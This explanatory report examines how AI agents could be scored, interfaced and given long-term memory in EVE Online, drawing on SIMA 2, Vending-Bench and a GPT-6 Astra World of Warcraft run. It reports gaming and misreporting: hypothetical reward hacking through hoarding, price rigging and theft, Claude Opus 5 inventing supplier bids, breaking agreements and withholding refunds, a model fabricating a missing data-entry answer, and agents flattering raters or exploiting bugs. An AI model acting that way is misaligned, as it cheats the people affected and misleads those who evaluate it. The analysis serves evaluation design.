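Wealth in ISK is the obvious candidate for a score because the game already tracks it. Scoring only the bank balance would penalise an agent for buying a ship or a factory, so researchers would also have to price its possessions and include them.

Suppose an agent holds 1,000 copies of a ship part that last sold for 10 million ISK each, but buyers want only 50. If the researchers multiplied the stock by the last price, they would value it at 10 billion ISK, but the agent could raise at most 500 million at that price. It might sell some of the other 950 for less, but it has no offers for them.

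Suppose each part costs 6 million ISK to build and the researchers reward the agent for paper wealth. The first 50 parts each earn a profit of 4 million by either measure. The 51st still adds 4 million to paper wealth, even though the agent has spent 6 million on something that nobody wants at that price. The agent would therefore build that part and hundreds more.

The agent would also learn to hoard parts and refuse reasonable offers. If it sold a single part for 9 million, that would become the last price, and the value of the remaining 999 would fall by almost a billion. It would learn to rig prices too, because paying a friend 20 million for one more part would double its paper wealth to about 20 billion.

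An agent rewarded for realisable wealth would do better to build 50 parts, sell them and look for another product. Researchers could estimate realisable wealth by checking how much of its stock the agent could sell to current buyers. An accomplice could still inflate the estimate by posting false buy offers, but would risk any player accepting them.

Players have already exploited a scoring rule of this kind in EVE. In 2012 the studio, then called CCP, began awarding loyalty points for destroying enemy ships. Players could exchange the points for goods, and the number they earned depended on the average recent price of what they destroyed. According to Kotaku, one player bought a worthless item for a billion ISK, which raised its average price from 1 ISK to about half a billion. He then put the item on a ship and had a friend blow up the ship.

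CCP's *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) attributes the scheme to five players, who used it for about two weeks before reporting it. They told the press they had made five trillion ISK, which Engadget says includes money from an earlier bug in the same system. CCP took away the points, returned the ISK the players had invested and changed the price calculation. The players knew they had found a loophole and eventually reported it, but an agent in training would have no reason to report one unless the researchers rewarded it for doing so.

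### Theft, cartels and specification gaming

A score that counted only realisable wealth would still ignore how the agent acquired it, so theft would count as income. In one case, the top executive of Ebank, a bank run by EVE players, stole deposits when the bank held about 8.9 trillion ISK for 6,000 customers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Eve Online game player embezzles virtual money creates real trouble*.

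An agent that gained market power would also score well. Varoufakis (2014), in *War spikes in the Eve Online universe*, argues that textbook supply and demand are a poor guide to EVE, where the whole point is to corner markets, form cartels and gain power over prices. The alliance Goonswarm once paid its members to kill anyone mining oxygen isotopes, a widely used fuel. The price of the isotopes rose from 450 ISK a unit to more than 1,500. An agent that had stocked up beforehand would have more than tripled its money without producing anything.

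Whether such a score is mistaken depends on what DeepMind wants to study. A successful cartel is a fine result for research on strategy, but it may be a failure for research on how people and AI can live together. Specification gaming occurs when a system meets the letter of a goal but misses its purpose, so researchers have to decide what the purpose is before they can recognise a case.

A case from July 2026 involves a much simpler business. The start-up Andon Labs gives an AI model $500 to run vending machines for a simulated year. The model orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the headline score is the money left at the end of the year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival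 agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Opus 5 set a record in the solo version of the test, with an average final balance of $11,182. According to TechFeed, the trouble arose in a competitive version, where Opus 5 still came second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. The score does not show that refunds went unpaid.

Andon Labs has instructed models in this test to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, so one could argue that Opus 5 was only doing its job. But a model can score well without cheating its customers. In an earlier round, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 while refunding every customer and quoting real prices to suppliers, though it did join price cartels. The final balance doesn't show whether a model cheated its customers.

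Opus 5 was not learning from the vending score, so its behaviour did not result from faulty training during the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model learning to exploit a faulty reward in training and a model exploiting a badly specified task after deployment. DeepMind would have to watch for both. Even if it never trained an agent on ISK, simply telling one to get rich could produce similar behaviour.

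### Territory and survival

Scoring agents on territory would reward cooperation more than scoring them on wealth, since nobody holds a large region of EVE alone. For the same reason, territory is a poor score for an individual, because an agent could score well by joining the largest alliance and doing nothing. An agent that led an alliance might claim empty, unwanted systems or spend more on a war than the territory was worth. A single battle in 2014 destroyed an estimated 11 trillion ISK in assets, according to The Bottom Line's *The Greatest Battle That Never Was*. An agent rewarded for territory might have sent every ship it had to that battle, which an agent rewarded for wealth would have avoided.

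An alliance's size also doesn't show how vulnerable it is. Circle of Two had 4,000 members and stations throughout its territory, and it would have looked powerful on a map drawn the night before its lead diplomat, known as The Judge, betrayed it. He stole more than a trillion ISK and handed the stations to its enemies, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *You will lose both hands* recounts.

Survival might be a better test of long-term judgement, but EVE pilots come back as clones, so researchers would have to count lost ships or check whether the agent's corporation still existed. An agent could avoid losing ships by never leaving the station. Yet losses are often worth accepting. Four DeepMind agents finished Minecraft despite 605 deaths, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. A corporation's survival is harder to fake, though one that owns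 a single mining ship and makes no enemies could last for years.

### Tasks and ratings

Researchers could instead set tasks, such as delivering 10,000 units of tritanium to a given station by Friday. SIMA 2, DeepMind's general game-playing agent, already follows instructions in other games. Tasks are easy to check and can gradually get harder, but the agent may complete them in ways the researchers don't want, such as robbing a miner of the tritanium.

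An agent may also report success that it has not had. In one of the settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, a model doing data entry fabricated an answer for a missing task instead of leaving it out or reporting the problem. An agent asked for prices at ten stations could likewise invent the tenth price if it failed to reach that station. In EVE, the researchers could catch this by comparing the agent's report with the game's log. A set of tasks also doesn't test whether an agent can choose sensible goals, because it always receives them.

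Ratings by human partners could cover qualities that are hard to count, such as whether an agent is reliable or good company. But people also give high ratings for the wrong reasons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward favours length. An agent in EVE could earn high ratings by flattering its partners or giving them ISK. Its corporation might also rate it highly for robbing strangers, so researchers would need ratings from the strangers too. They would also have to repeat the ratings, because an agent could later betray partners who had rated it well. The members of Circle of Two trusted The Judge enough to let him negotiate for them, and would probably have rated him favourably the day before the theft.

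### Combining several measures

DeepMind could combine these measures, but adding them up would create new problems. If breaking a promise lowered an agent's score by the equivalent of 100 million ISK, the agent would score highest by breaking promises whenever doing so earned more than that. It would be safer to fail any run in which the agent broke an agreement, however rich the agent became. The researchers would then have to define an agreement precisely enough for a computer to recognise a breach, even though much of the game's bargaining takes place in casual conversation.

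They could also keep some measures out of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording a system's performance on its real task separately from its reward. For the agent with 1,000 ship parts, a record of completed sales would be enough, because it would show that the agent had sold nothing for a month despite having 10 billion ISK in paper wealth.

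## How an AI agent sees the game and acts in it

DeepMind's agents need an interface, which is a way to get information out of the game and commands into it. Much of the game's difficulty depends on this interface. Some agents look at the screen and use a keyboard and mouse, as people do. Others read structured data, such as tables of prices, and act by running code.

Suppose an agent wants to sell a cruiser for 11.9 million ISK. If it works through the screen, it receives an image, finds the market window, reads the competing prices, moves the mouse to the sell button, types its price and clicks to confirm. It then needs another image to check that the offer has appeared. With a data interface, it requests the current offers as a table, sends one command with the ship, station and price, and receives a confirmation. This avoids screen-reading errors such as a misread zero, which can ruin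 the sale, and leaves choosing the price as the only hard part.

DeepMind has not disclosed what interface its EVE agents use. Moufarek and Bolton describe SIMA, the laboratory's screen-based agent, without saying whether it will play EVE. Both men belong to the SIMA 2 team, so SIMA is a plausible candidate. But the EVE agents could also act through code, as DeepMind's recent Minecraft agents did, according to Playtech's *Patru agenți AI au terminat Minecraft în 27 de ore*. The Office of the President of Iceland refers to a "specially designed version" of EVE Online for the research, which could mean one with a data connection for agents or simply one that runs offline.

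### SIMA and SIMA 2

Google DeepMind (2024) designed SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) to follow instructions in many 3D games, rather than get a high score in one. The first version learned more than 600 skills, such as turning left, climbing a ladder and opening a map. It could not reply to the user or reason in words about what it was doing.

SIMA 2 followed in November 2025 and can do both, because it runs on Gemini, Google's family of AI models for text and images. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the agent receives an instruction and a stream of video 720 pixels high. It writes its response as text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keyboard keys. It can also write out its reasoning or answer the user. It gets no hidden information from the game, so it knows its health or position only if the screen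 shows them.

The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, and trained it mainly on recordings of people playing. Some participants played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The recordings did not include the players' thoughts, so the larger Gemini Pro model wrote reasoning and dialogue to fit a small set of examples. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, in which SIMA 2 attempted tasks from saved moments in the games and earned a reward when an automatic check confirmed success.

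The team mixed ordinary training data with the game recordings to preserve Gemini's other abilities, but some still declined. SIMA 2 scored about 8 per cent lower than the original model on a programming test, 15 per cent lower on competition mathematics and 20 per cent lower on advanced science questions. The team considers these losses modest. They would matter more in EVE than in most of SIMA's games, because an agent in EVE has to work out whether mining is profitable as well as how to do it.

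### Results in familiar and unfamiliar games

In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 completed 65 per cent of its tasks, compared with 31 per cent for the first SIMA and 71 per cent for people, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Most tasks were short, such as picking berries, repairing a wall or opening an inventory. SIMA 2 was weakest at combat and gathering resources. To hunt a deer in the Viking game Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly, then chase the animal if it runs.

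The small gap between SIMA 2 and people is less informative than it looks. The SIMA Team warns that people tended to fail because they ran out of time, while agents tended to fail because they explored badly. Poor exploration would be a serious weakness in EVE, which does not give new pilots thirty-second tasks beside the objects they need.

Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2 per cent of the tasks and Gemini Pro 7.0 per cent, even after the team had worked on their instructions. These were 2025 models, and general models have improved since. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours, using screenshots and data on the player's position, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*. DeepMind might therefore need less specialised training for EVE than it did for SIMA 2.

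The team also tested SIMA 2 in games it had never seen in training. In a research version of Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while the first SIMA did so in only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. People who had never played the game succeeded in about 19 per cent of their first attempts at a selection of these tasks. In ASKA, another Viking game, first-time players succeeded in about 32 per cent of their first attempts. The team counted only first attempts because people learned how to play a game within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 could not learn that quickly, but it could improve with further training.

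### Learning from its own play

SIMA 2 can practise in a new game without recordings of people playing it. Gemini proposes a task that seems achievable in the current situation. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeats the process.

The team tried this in ASKA with a fixed set of tasks. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them, but after several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours. Since Gemini scored both the practice and the results, SIMA 2 may have learned partly to get high scores from Gemini rather than to do the tasks better. A separate test is more convincing. After practising on tasks chosen by Gemini, the agent built a shelter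 within an hour under human instruction, getting much further through the game than the original SIMA 2.

The same method could teach an agent to dock a ship or refine ore in EVE, because a video shows whether the agent succeeded. It would work less well for a decision to join an alliance, because the video might show a polite conversation and a signed agreement, but the alliance could collapse three months later.

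SIMA 2 also has a short memory. A model usually responds more slowly when it has more input to process, so the team kept the context window small to let the agent react in time. For example, if each image took up 250 tokens and the agent looked at four images a second, a window of 60,000 tokens would hold one minute of play. The agent would have no record of a pirate it had escaped two minutes earlier.

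In one experiment, the team partly got around this by using Gemini Pro, which was slower but reasoned better, to direct SIMA 2. At intervals, Gemini Pro reviewed the recent video, gave SIMA 2 its next instructions and wrote a summary to use in its next review. Together, the two models followed a complicated diagram to gather materials and build a campfire. An EVE agent could use the same arrangement, with one model planning a trading business while a faster one flies the ship.

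DeepMind had not announced a SIMA 3 by early December 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that DeepMind sees its newest world generator, Genie 4, as a possible training ground for SIMA. Genie 4's scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, long enough to practise steering but far too short for anything resembling EVE's economy. Other companies are working on screen-based agents. Sada (2026) reports in *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games* that the Chinese studio miHoYo has developed a model that plays its game Honkai: Star Rail with a mouse and keyboard.

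### The World of Warcraft run

In October 2026 a developer reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed the orc starting zone of World of Warcraft in about 40 minutes without dying or seeing any images of the game. World of Warcraft is an online fantasy game in which players do quests, such as killing a set number of boars, to make their characters stronger. Astra played on a private server that ran AzerothCore, an open-source reconstruction of the game's server software.

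The developer's program, agent-wow, connected Astra to the server but gave it no commands for walking, fighting or accepting quests. After a single prompt, Astra wrote the tools it needed, starting with a module that collected 28 types of message from the server and a script that turned them into a constantly updated description of the world. The script also sent Astra's actions back to the server. 克雷西 (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村* that where a person would see a boar running towards them, the agent received the boar's coordinates, direction, speed and health.

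Astra read the server's quest files to find out what to do. They listed who gave each quest, which quests had to come first and where the monsters appeared. To get around, it wrote another program that loaded the server's navigation mesh, a map of where characters can walk, and calculated a route as a series of points.

Astra also made some sensible decisions that its instructions had not mentioned. It sold junk, switched to better weapons and learned new abilities before entering the zone's final cave. It also accepted both of the cave's quests first, so it needed only one trip.

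In several places, the navigation mesh marked the ground as passable where there should have been a wall. The map's collision data, which should stop characters from passing through solid objects, also had gaps there, so Astra walked through. The developer called this exploiting map bugs, but Astra had no image of a wall from which it could tell that anything was wrong, while an agent using the screen would probably have gone around.

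The developer compares using quest files to a player spending hours on Wowhead, a popular guide to the game. Tom's Hardware objects that the server's files are better than a guide because the server runs on them. *GPT-6 Astra прошел стартовую зону World of Warcraft* (2026) also argues that the run has limited value as a game benchmark, since ordinary players can't access those files. The run is strong evidence that Astra can build working tools for a complicated system, but much weaker evidence about exploration, because Astra never had to search for a quest or a monster.

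### Why EVE's database would give too much away

EVE would be an awkward game for SIMA 2 because much of it takes place in windows full of small text, including market offers, ship equipment, factory jobs and lists of nearby pilots. An agent has to find the right window, scroll to the right row and notice whether a price is in thousands or millions. Some of this text could be hard to read in an image 720 pixels high. If the agent lost money, researchers might not know whether it had made a bad investment or misread a number.

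A data interface would remove that uncertainty and make long experiments cheaper, since a short table usually takes up fewer tokens than a series of images. It need not give the agent an unfair advantage, because researchers could supply exactly the information that a player in its position could find out. EVE already has an official data service that lets players' own programs read market offers, and many traders analyse them in spreadsheets.

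An agent that could read the whole database, however, could succeed without having to judge risks. Suppose it regularly delivers cruisers worth 12 million ISK to a trading centre. The short route takes 20 minutes, but pirates lie in wait there on one trip in ten. The long route takes 40 minutes and is safe. A player who always takes the short route will lose about one cruiser in ten. She could do better by sending a friend ahead to scout, checking where other ships have recently been destroyed or learning when the pirates usually play. An agent that can look up the position of every ship would take the short route nine times in ten, switch to the long one when pirates are waiting, and never lose a cruiser.

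The database would also expose other players' secrets. EVE's market does not show who is behind an offer, so six sellers who raise their prices on the same morning may be competitors reacting to a shortage or six characters belonging to one person. A trader has to work out which is more likely, but an agent with access to the account records could check. It could also read an alliance's private messages and learn about a war before the alliance's members did.

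An agent with direct access to the server could also try requests that no button in EVE's normal game program produces. If the server accepted one by mistake, the agent might move goods without paying for transport, much as Astra passed through a wall. Fenris would want to know about the bug, but researchers would have to exclude the resulting profits from any measure of the agent's trading ability.

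DeepMind could measure how much the interface matters by running the same agent in three ways. Suppose it earned 40 million ISK a month using the screen, 70 million using data tables limited to what a player can know, and 200 million using the full database. Difficulty with reading the screen and clicking would then have cost it 30 million a month, and the hidden information would have added 130 million. If researchers published only the last figure, readers could attribute to trading skill what the agent earned from hidden information.

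### How quickly an agent has to think in EVE Online

EVE's physics simulation, which moves the ships, updates only once a second. Most games update 20 to 120 times a second, according to EVE Online's *Server Deep Dive* (2025). The studio chose the slow rate so that huge battles would work over the dial-up modems common when the game appeared. Actions that do not affect the physics do not have to wait for the next update. The server averages about 0.7 operations a second for each connected player.

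A second can decide a fight. According to EVE University, a player-run school, the server applies damage as soon as a pilot fires a gun but reports it only with the next update. A pilot can therefore be dead for up to a second without knowing it. An agent that needs another ten seconds to think will be acting on information that is ten updates old.

Much of the game allows more time for decisions. Skill training and factory jobs usually take so long that an agent could spend five minutes on either decision without losing much. Negotiations between alliances can last for days. Trading falls in between. A manufacturer can think overnight about which ship to build next, but a badly underpriced cruiser may sell to another buyer within seconds.

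Travel can require both kinds of thinking within a few minutes. After passing through a gate, a ship stays hidden for about a minute unless it moves. An agent that takes ten seconds per decision could use that time to look at the ships nearby, consult its notes about their owners and choose an escape route. Once it moves, an attacker might need only three seconds to lock on to it. The agent's next decision would come too late, so before moving it would have to give a simple program or a faster model instructions, such as "return to the gate if anyone locks on".

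The largest battles can give a slow agent more time because the servers slow the game down, a feature players call time dilation. At a tenth of normal speed, ten seconds of thought take up one second of game time. CCP Veritas, a developer at the studio, proposed the feature in *Introducing Time Dilation (TiDi)* (2011). He wanted to exempt the timers that determine when a damaged structure becomes vulnerable again, because slowing them would let players change when that happens. Under that plan, an agent would get extra time to choose its targets but no extra time to reach the battle.

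EVE Online's studio has raised the possibility of faster updates. In a test on a small server with 500 players, a newer system delivered changes to ships' appearance at the equivalent of 90 updates a second. Appearance is much simpler to update than movement and combat. If the studio speeds those up too, agents that are only just fast enough today will be too slow.

### Fast reactions in EVE Vanguard

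In the shooter EVE Vanguard, slow thinking is a problem almost all the time. An opponent running at five metres a second past a doorway two metres wide is visible for 0.4 seconds. An agent that needs half a second to process an image and press a key will shoot at an empty doorway, even if it identifies the opponent and aims correctly. Combat was already among SIMA 2's weakest skills in slower games.

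A data interface could give the agent an unfair advantage. If it received every opponent's coordinates, it could aim without finding anyone on the screen, and it would know who was waiting behind a wall. Shooter players call programs that do these things aimbots and wallhacks, and studios ban people for using them. Researchers would have to withhold the positions of hidden opponents as well as slow the agent to human reaction times, because a slower agent would still know who was behind the wall.

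Moufarek and Bolton want to use EVE Online and Vanguard together to study agents that combine "twitch-level tactics" with strategy across a galaxy. A pair of models like Gemini Pro and SIMA 2 might be able to do this. The slower model could decide which building to search for loot, and the faster one could control movement and shooting. If four opponents appeared in a room the slower model had predicted would be empty, the faster one would have to decide by itself whether to fight or leave the loot behind.

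## Remembering for months and learning without forgetting

The agent in the earlier illustration takes in 21.6 million tokens in a month. A common word such as "ship" is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "tritanium" or a price such as 11,900,000 takes several. The AI company Anthropic says 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so a month of play would fill about 54,000 pages.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which appeared in September, each accept up to one million tokens at once. AI Toolbox lists about the same limit for the newer Gemini 4 models. The agent's month of play would need almost 22 context windows of that size, and the five months between a promise broken in January and a station lost in June would need 108.

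A larger window would help, but everything the agent reread would cost money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 per million input tokens, so reading the month's record once would cost about $173. If the agent made one decision a minute and read a full window of a million tokens each time, the month would cost $345,600, or $8,640 at Anthropic's discounted rate for text the model has already processed.

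Models also use some parts of a long context window better than others. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports that performance can fall sharply as the input gets longer and the task harder, and that it also depends on where the evidence appears in the text. Google Cloud's developer guide, *Long context*, advertises retrieval above 99 per cent from Gemini's window, but finding one stated fact is the easy case. Working out that an ally has become dangerous may require combining three facts from three different weeks.

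An agent that plays for months therefore needs notes outside its context window. An agent built on SIMA 2 would need them within minutes, because DeepMind kept SIMA 2's window small for speed.

### An ally who changes sides

To keep notes, an agent has to decide what to write down, compress it, find it again and discard it when it no longer applies. Each step can fail. Suppose the agent runs the cruiser business from the earlier example. In March, Ilva, a pilot from the corporation Red Lantern, escorts four of the agent's haulers safely to the trading centre. On 20 April, Red Lantern joins an alliance that is at war with the agent's customers. Ilva has no quarrel with the agent, but her new allies want to take its cargo.

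An agent that writes notes has to choose what to record before it knows what will matter. In March it may record Ilva's fee and leave out her questions about when the haulers depart. Storage space is a smaller difficulty. One 50-token note an hour comes to 36,000 tokens a month, a six-hundredth of what the agent saw, and a million-token window would hold more than two years of such notes.

The agent may also write down a conclusion without the evidence. The note "Ilva is trustworthy" has no date or reason, so the agent cannot judge later whether it still holds. It would be better to write that she escorted four haulers between 3 and 28 March and belonged to Red Lantern at the time. The agent should also record which player told it something, because a rival might start a rumour to get it into the agent's notes.

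Different kinds of notes also go out of date at different speeds. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish memories of particular events, general facts and procedures. Ilva's escorts are events, so a note that they happened will always be true. Her corporation's neutrality is a general fact, and it ended on 20 April. The agent's procedure of sending a scout ahead works until its enemies learn to let the scout pass.

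When the window fills up, the software around the model usually replaces the older text with a summary, a step developers call context compaction. The agent loses the original unless it has saved a copy elsewhere. For example, "Ilva will escort us until the end of March for 2 million ISK a trip" may become "Ilva escorts our haulers", which gives the agent no reason to check whether the arrangement has ended. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, warn that compaction can erase such constraints silently.

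Repeated compaction makes this worse. If a detail has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each summary, it has about a 34 per cent chance of surviving the 21 or so summaries that a month of play would require.

On 2 May the agent plans a large delivery and searches its notes for a reliable escort. The search returns the four successful trips but misses a note from 20 April about Red Lantern's new alliance, because it mentions neither Ilva nor escorts. The agent hires Ilva and tells her the route. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term functional forgetting for cases like this, in which a memory still exists but the agent can no longer reach it.

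The same paper proposes four checks for locating a memory failure: whether the memory still exists, whether the agent can find it, whether the agent uses it, and whether using it improves the result. Here the note exists but the search misses it, so the second check fails. If the search had returned the note and the agent had hired Ilva anyway, the third check would have failed. If the agent had turned her down and hired a worse pilot who lost the cargo, the fourth check would have failed. The repairs differ too, because a better search wouldn't help an agent that ignores what it finds. In this case the agent could have looked Ilva up, because EVE shows any pilot's current corporation.

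Deleting old notes also causes problems. An agent that deleted everything older than three months would keep mineral prices long after they had changed, but delete a six-month treaty while it was still in force. If it deleted everything about Ilva once she changed sides, it would forget that she knows its routes and timetable, which matters more now than it did in March. It would do better to keep the notes and mark the alliance as ended on 20 April. But an agent that never deletes anything has more outdated entries to search through, some of which will contradict each other.

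### How well agents work from notes

Nijkamp and colleagues at Salesforce ran a note-keeping agent for ten days to reproduce a published result about reinforcement learning, while a person checked on it once a day. The software woke the agent 211 times, and the agent lost its working context 47 times. After each loss it read a short checkpoint file, then the person's earlier decisions, its plan and its open questions.

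The agent regularly rewrote the checkpoint to keep it current and cited the source file for every number in it. It also kept a journal that it only added to, and it relied on the journal when the journal was newer than the checkpoint. A similar rule could have saved the cruiser business if the agent had recorded Red Lantern's change of sides under Ilva's name.

The agent reproduced the result, though it referred 25 questions to the person. At one point, a helper process stopped watching a running job too early, which could leave computers idle for hours. The agent added a rule against this to every helper's instructions, but it happened again. After that, the software blocked helpers from stopping while their jobs were running, and the problem did not return. An EVE agent might likewise need a program that blocks departures without a scout, because a note recommending scouts may not be enough.

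Nijkamp and colleagues describe the run as accumulation rather than learning, because the underlying model never changed. They present it as proof that such an agent can work, and they ran no second agent without the notes for comparison. The project also had no opponents or shifting alliances.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, measured more directly how much notes help. They trained a small open model with 4 billion parameters on four kinds of long task: shopping over six sessions, repairing software, researching questions in a fixed collection of documents, and improving machine-learning models. The agent could lose its context in the middle of a task, but it could write, search and revise files that lasted until the task ended. Its reward depended only on the task, so it had to learn which notes were worth keeping.

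After training, the agent completed 54.4 per cent of 512 test tasks, up from 17.4 per cent. A model that Luo and colleagues trained on the same tasks to summarise its context completed 48.0 per cent. Both completed about 97 per cent of the shopping tasks. The largest gap was in machine-learning research, where the agent with files completed 38.3 per cent of tasks and the summariser 24.2 per cent.

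A third model was trained to use six special memory tools and reached only 25.3 per cent. It called those tools in just 53 of 261,941 responses during training. Luo and colleagues suspect the tools were too unfamiliar, whereas ordinary file commands had appeared many times in the model's original training. DeepMind could therefore let its agents keep plain text files before it designs a special memory system for EVE.

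Luo and colleagues then altered the saved files at the point where the agent first lost its context. Blanking them lowered the average success rate by 14.1 percentage points, which shows that the agent depended on what it had written. Replacing them with notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5 points, so irrelevant notes were almost as bad as none. The experiment provides little evidence about remembering for months, however, because the agent lost its files at the end of every task.

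Some models also make better use of notes than others. Anthropic gave two of its models persistent files while they played the card game Slay the Spire. The files improved Claude Fable 5's play three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's. If DeepMind changed both the model and the memory system between two EVE experiments, it could not tell which change had caused an improvement.

### Storing knowledge in notes or in the model

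An agent can also learn through changes to the model itself. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input, and training changes them. The CLE Team, which built the benchmark *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), writes both kinds of learning as one update:

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the agent's weights, s is whatever the agent has stored outside them, e is its latest experience, and U is the learning method. An agent that only keeps notes changes s but not θ.

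People can read notes, correct them and delete them one at a time. When Ilva changes sides, one edit can correct the agent's notes about her. If the agent had trained on hundreds of successful trips with her, its trust would be spread over many weights along with everything else it had learned about escorts, and researchers would struggle to remove that trust without affecting the rest.

Storing skills in the weights has advantages. A pilot under attack has no time to search a file on evasive flying, and written instructions rarely capture a skill completely. Knowledge in the weights is available at once and may carry over to situations the notes don't cover. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* considers weights most suitable for knowledge that is stable, well tested and frequently used. By that standard, an agent in EVE would do better to keep prices, treaties and reputations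 in notes, and to learn flying, fighting and reading a market through training.

### Why training on one skill can erase another

Researchers found in 1989 that a neural network trained on one task after another can lose what it learned first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the tasks share weights, and training on the new task changes those weights without preserving performance on the old one.

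A network with only two weights, a and b, can show the effect. Suppose it mines perfectly when a is 2, whatever the value of b, and fights perfectly when a and b add up to 6. After training on mining, a is 2 and b is 0. Training on combat then has to raise the sum by 4. Both weights affect the sum equally, so ordinary training raises each by 2, giving a = 4 and b = 2. The network now fights perfectly but mines badly. It could have done both with a = 2 and b = 4, but nothing in the combat training showed that a mattered for mining.

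One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. The mining examples move a back towards 2 while the combat examples keep the sum at 6, so the network settles on 2 and 4. DeepMind's Atari system already replayed stored moves from the game it was learning. Replay is harder in EVE because the rules change. If an expansion weakens a certain missile, replaying old battles will still train the agent to use it. Researchers would have to work out which recordings are still valid, much as the agent has to with its notes.

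Researchers can also limit how far training may change the weights that matter for old skills. The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation, which a team led from DeepMind published in 2017. It adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

total error = error on the new task + λ × the sum, over all weights, of importance × (new value − old value)²

The importance of a weight is an estimate of how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. In the example, a is important for mining and b is not, so with a strong penalty, training leaves a close to 2 and raises b to about 4. But every protected skill leaves less room for new ones. The penalty also hinders useful changes. If an expansion alters mining itself, the agent has to change the weights that the method protects.

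The third remedy gives each task its own parameters. The network keeps a = 2 and b = 0 and gains a new weight, c, which it uses only in combat. Training sets c to 4, so the three weights add up to 6 in combat and mining is unaffected. But the network grows with every task, and something has to decide which parameters to use at any moment. Activities in EVE also overlap. A miner attacked by pirates needs to fight or flee within seconds, and whether she should abandon her ore depends on its price.

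### Measuring forgetting after an expansion

A common measure compares an agent's best earlier score on each task with its final score:

forgetting = the average, over all tasks, of (best earlier score − final score)

Suppose researchers train an agent on mining, trading and combat, and it scores 80, 70 and 60 out of 100 (invented figures). An expansion then changes the weapons, the market fees and the places where ore is found. The researchers train the agent on the new combat and trading rules and test all three skills again. They also test a copy of the agent saved before the expansion.

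| Skill | Best score before the expansion | Saved copy under the new rules | Retrained agent under the new rules | Forgetting by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 80 | 75 | 62 | 18 |
| Trading | 70 | 60 | 64 | 6 |
| Combat | 60 | 40 | 66 | −6 |

The average is (18 + 6 − 6) ÷ 3 = 6 points. This looks mild only because the improvement in combat offsets part of the loss in mining.

The saved copy shows that the formula also fails to separate the effects of the expansion from those of the new training. The copy has learned and forgotten nothing since the expansion, yet it mines 5 points worse than before because the ore has moved. The other 13 points of the retrained agent's loss in mining came from its new training. In trading, the expansion lowered the agent's score by 10 points and the new training raised it by 4, but the formula counts the remaining 6-point loss as forgetting.

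Researchers can run this comparison in the offline copy of EVE. They would also need to report how much the agent learned, because an agent that learned nothing new would have a perfect forgetting score as long as the rules stayed the same.

The formula also works for agents that keep notes, but a drop then has different possible causes. The agent may have deleted the right note, failed to find it or followed an outdated one. Running the same agent with empty files, as Luo and colleagues did, would show how much it depends on its notes.

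### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* tests whether agents get better at professional work as they gain experience. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. Each task has five assignments, or levels, in the same job, and later levels build on earlier ones. In one task, a team makes computer chips from an old version of an open-source design. The agent first finds out which later bug fixes affect the chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts and tests the fixes, prepares a security review and finally writes a list of known faults for customers.

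An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it does not reach count as failed. It takes the tasks in a fixed order and may carry notes from one to the next, but its weights never change. In one version of the exam, it gets one attempt at each level. In the other, an agent that fails learns which broad category of requirement it missed and may try once more.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, working in the company's Claude Code software, did best. It passed 42.2 per cent of the 600 levels with one attempt and 47.7 per cent with two. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 33.2 per cent with two attempts. The exam did not include Anthropic's Fable models or OpenAI's GPT-6, so it probably understates what the strongest agents could do by December.

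With two attempts, Opus 5 passed the first level in 103 of the 120 tasks, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. An agent that fails a level drops out of that task for good, so these counts would fall even if it never lost track of its earlier work. Of the tasks in which it was still running, Opus 5 passed 66 per cent at the second level, 69 per cent at the third, 85 per cent at the fourth and 70 per cent at the fifth. Its pass rate therefore did not fall steadily, although the tasks that remained may have been the ones that suited it best.

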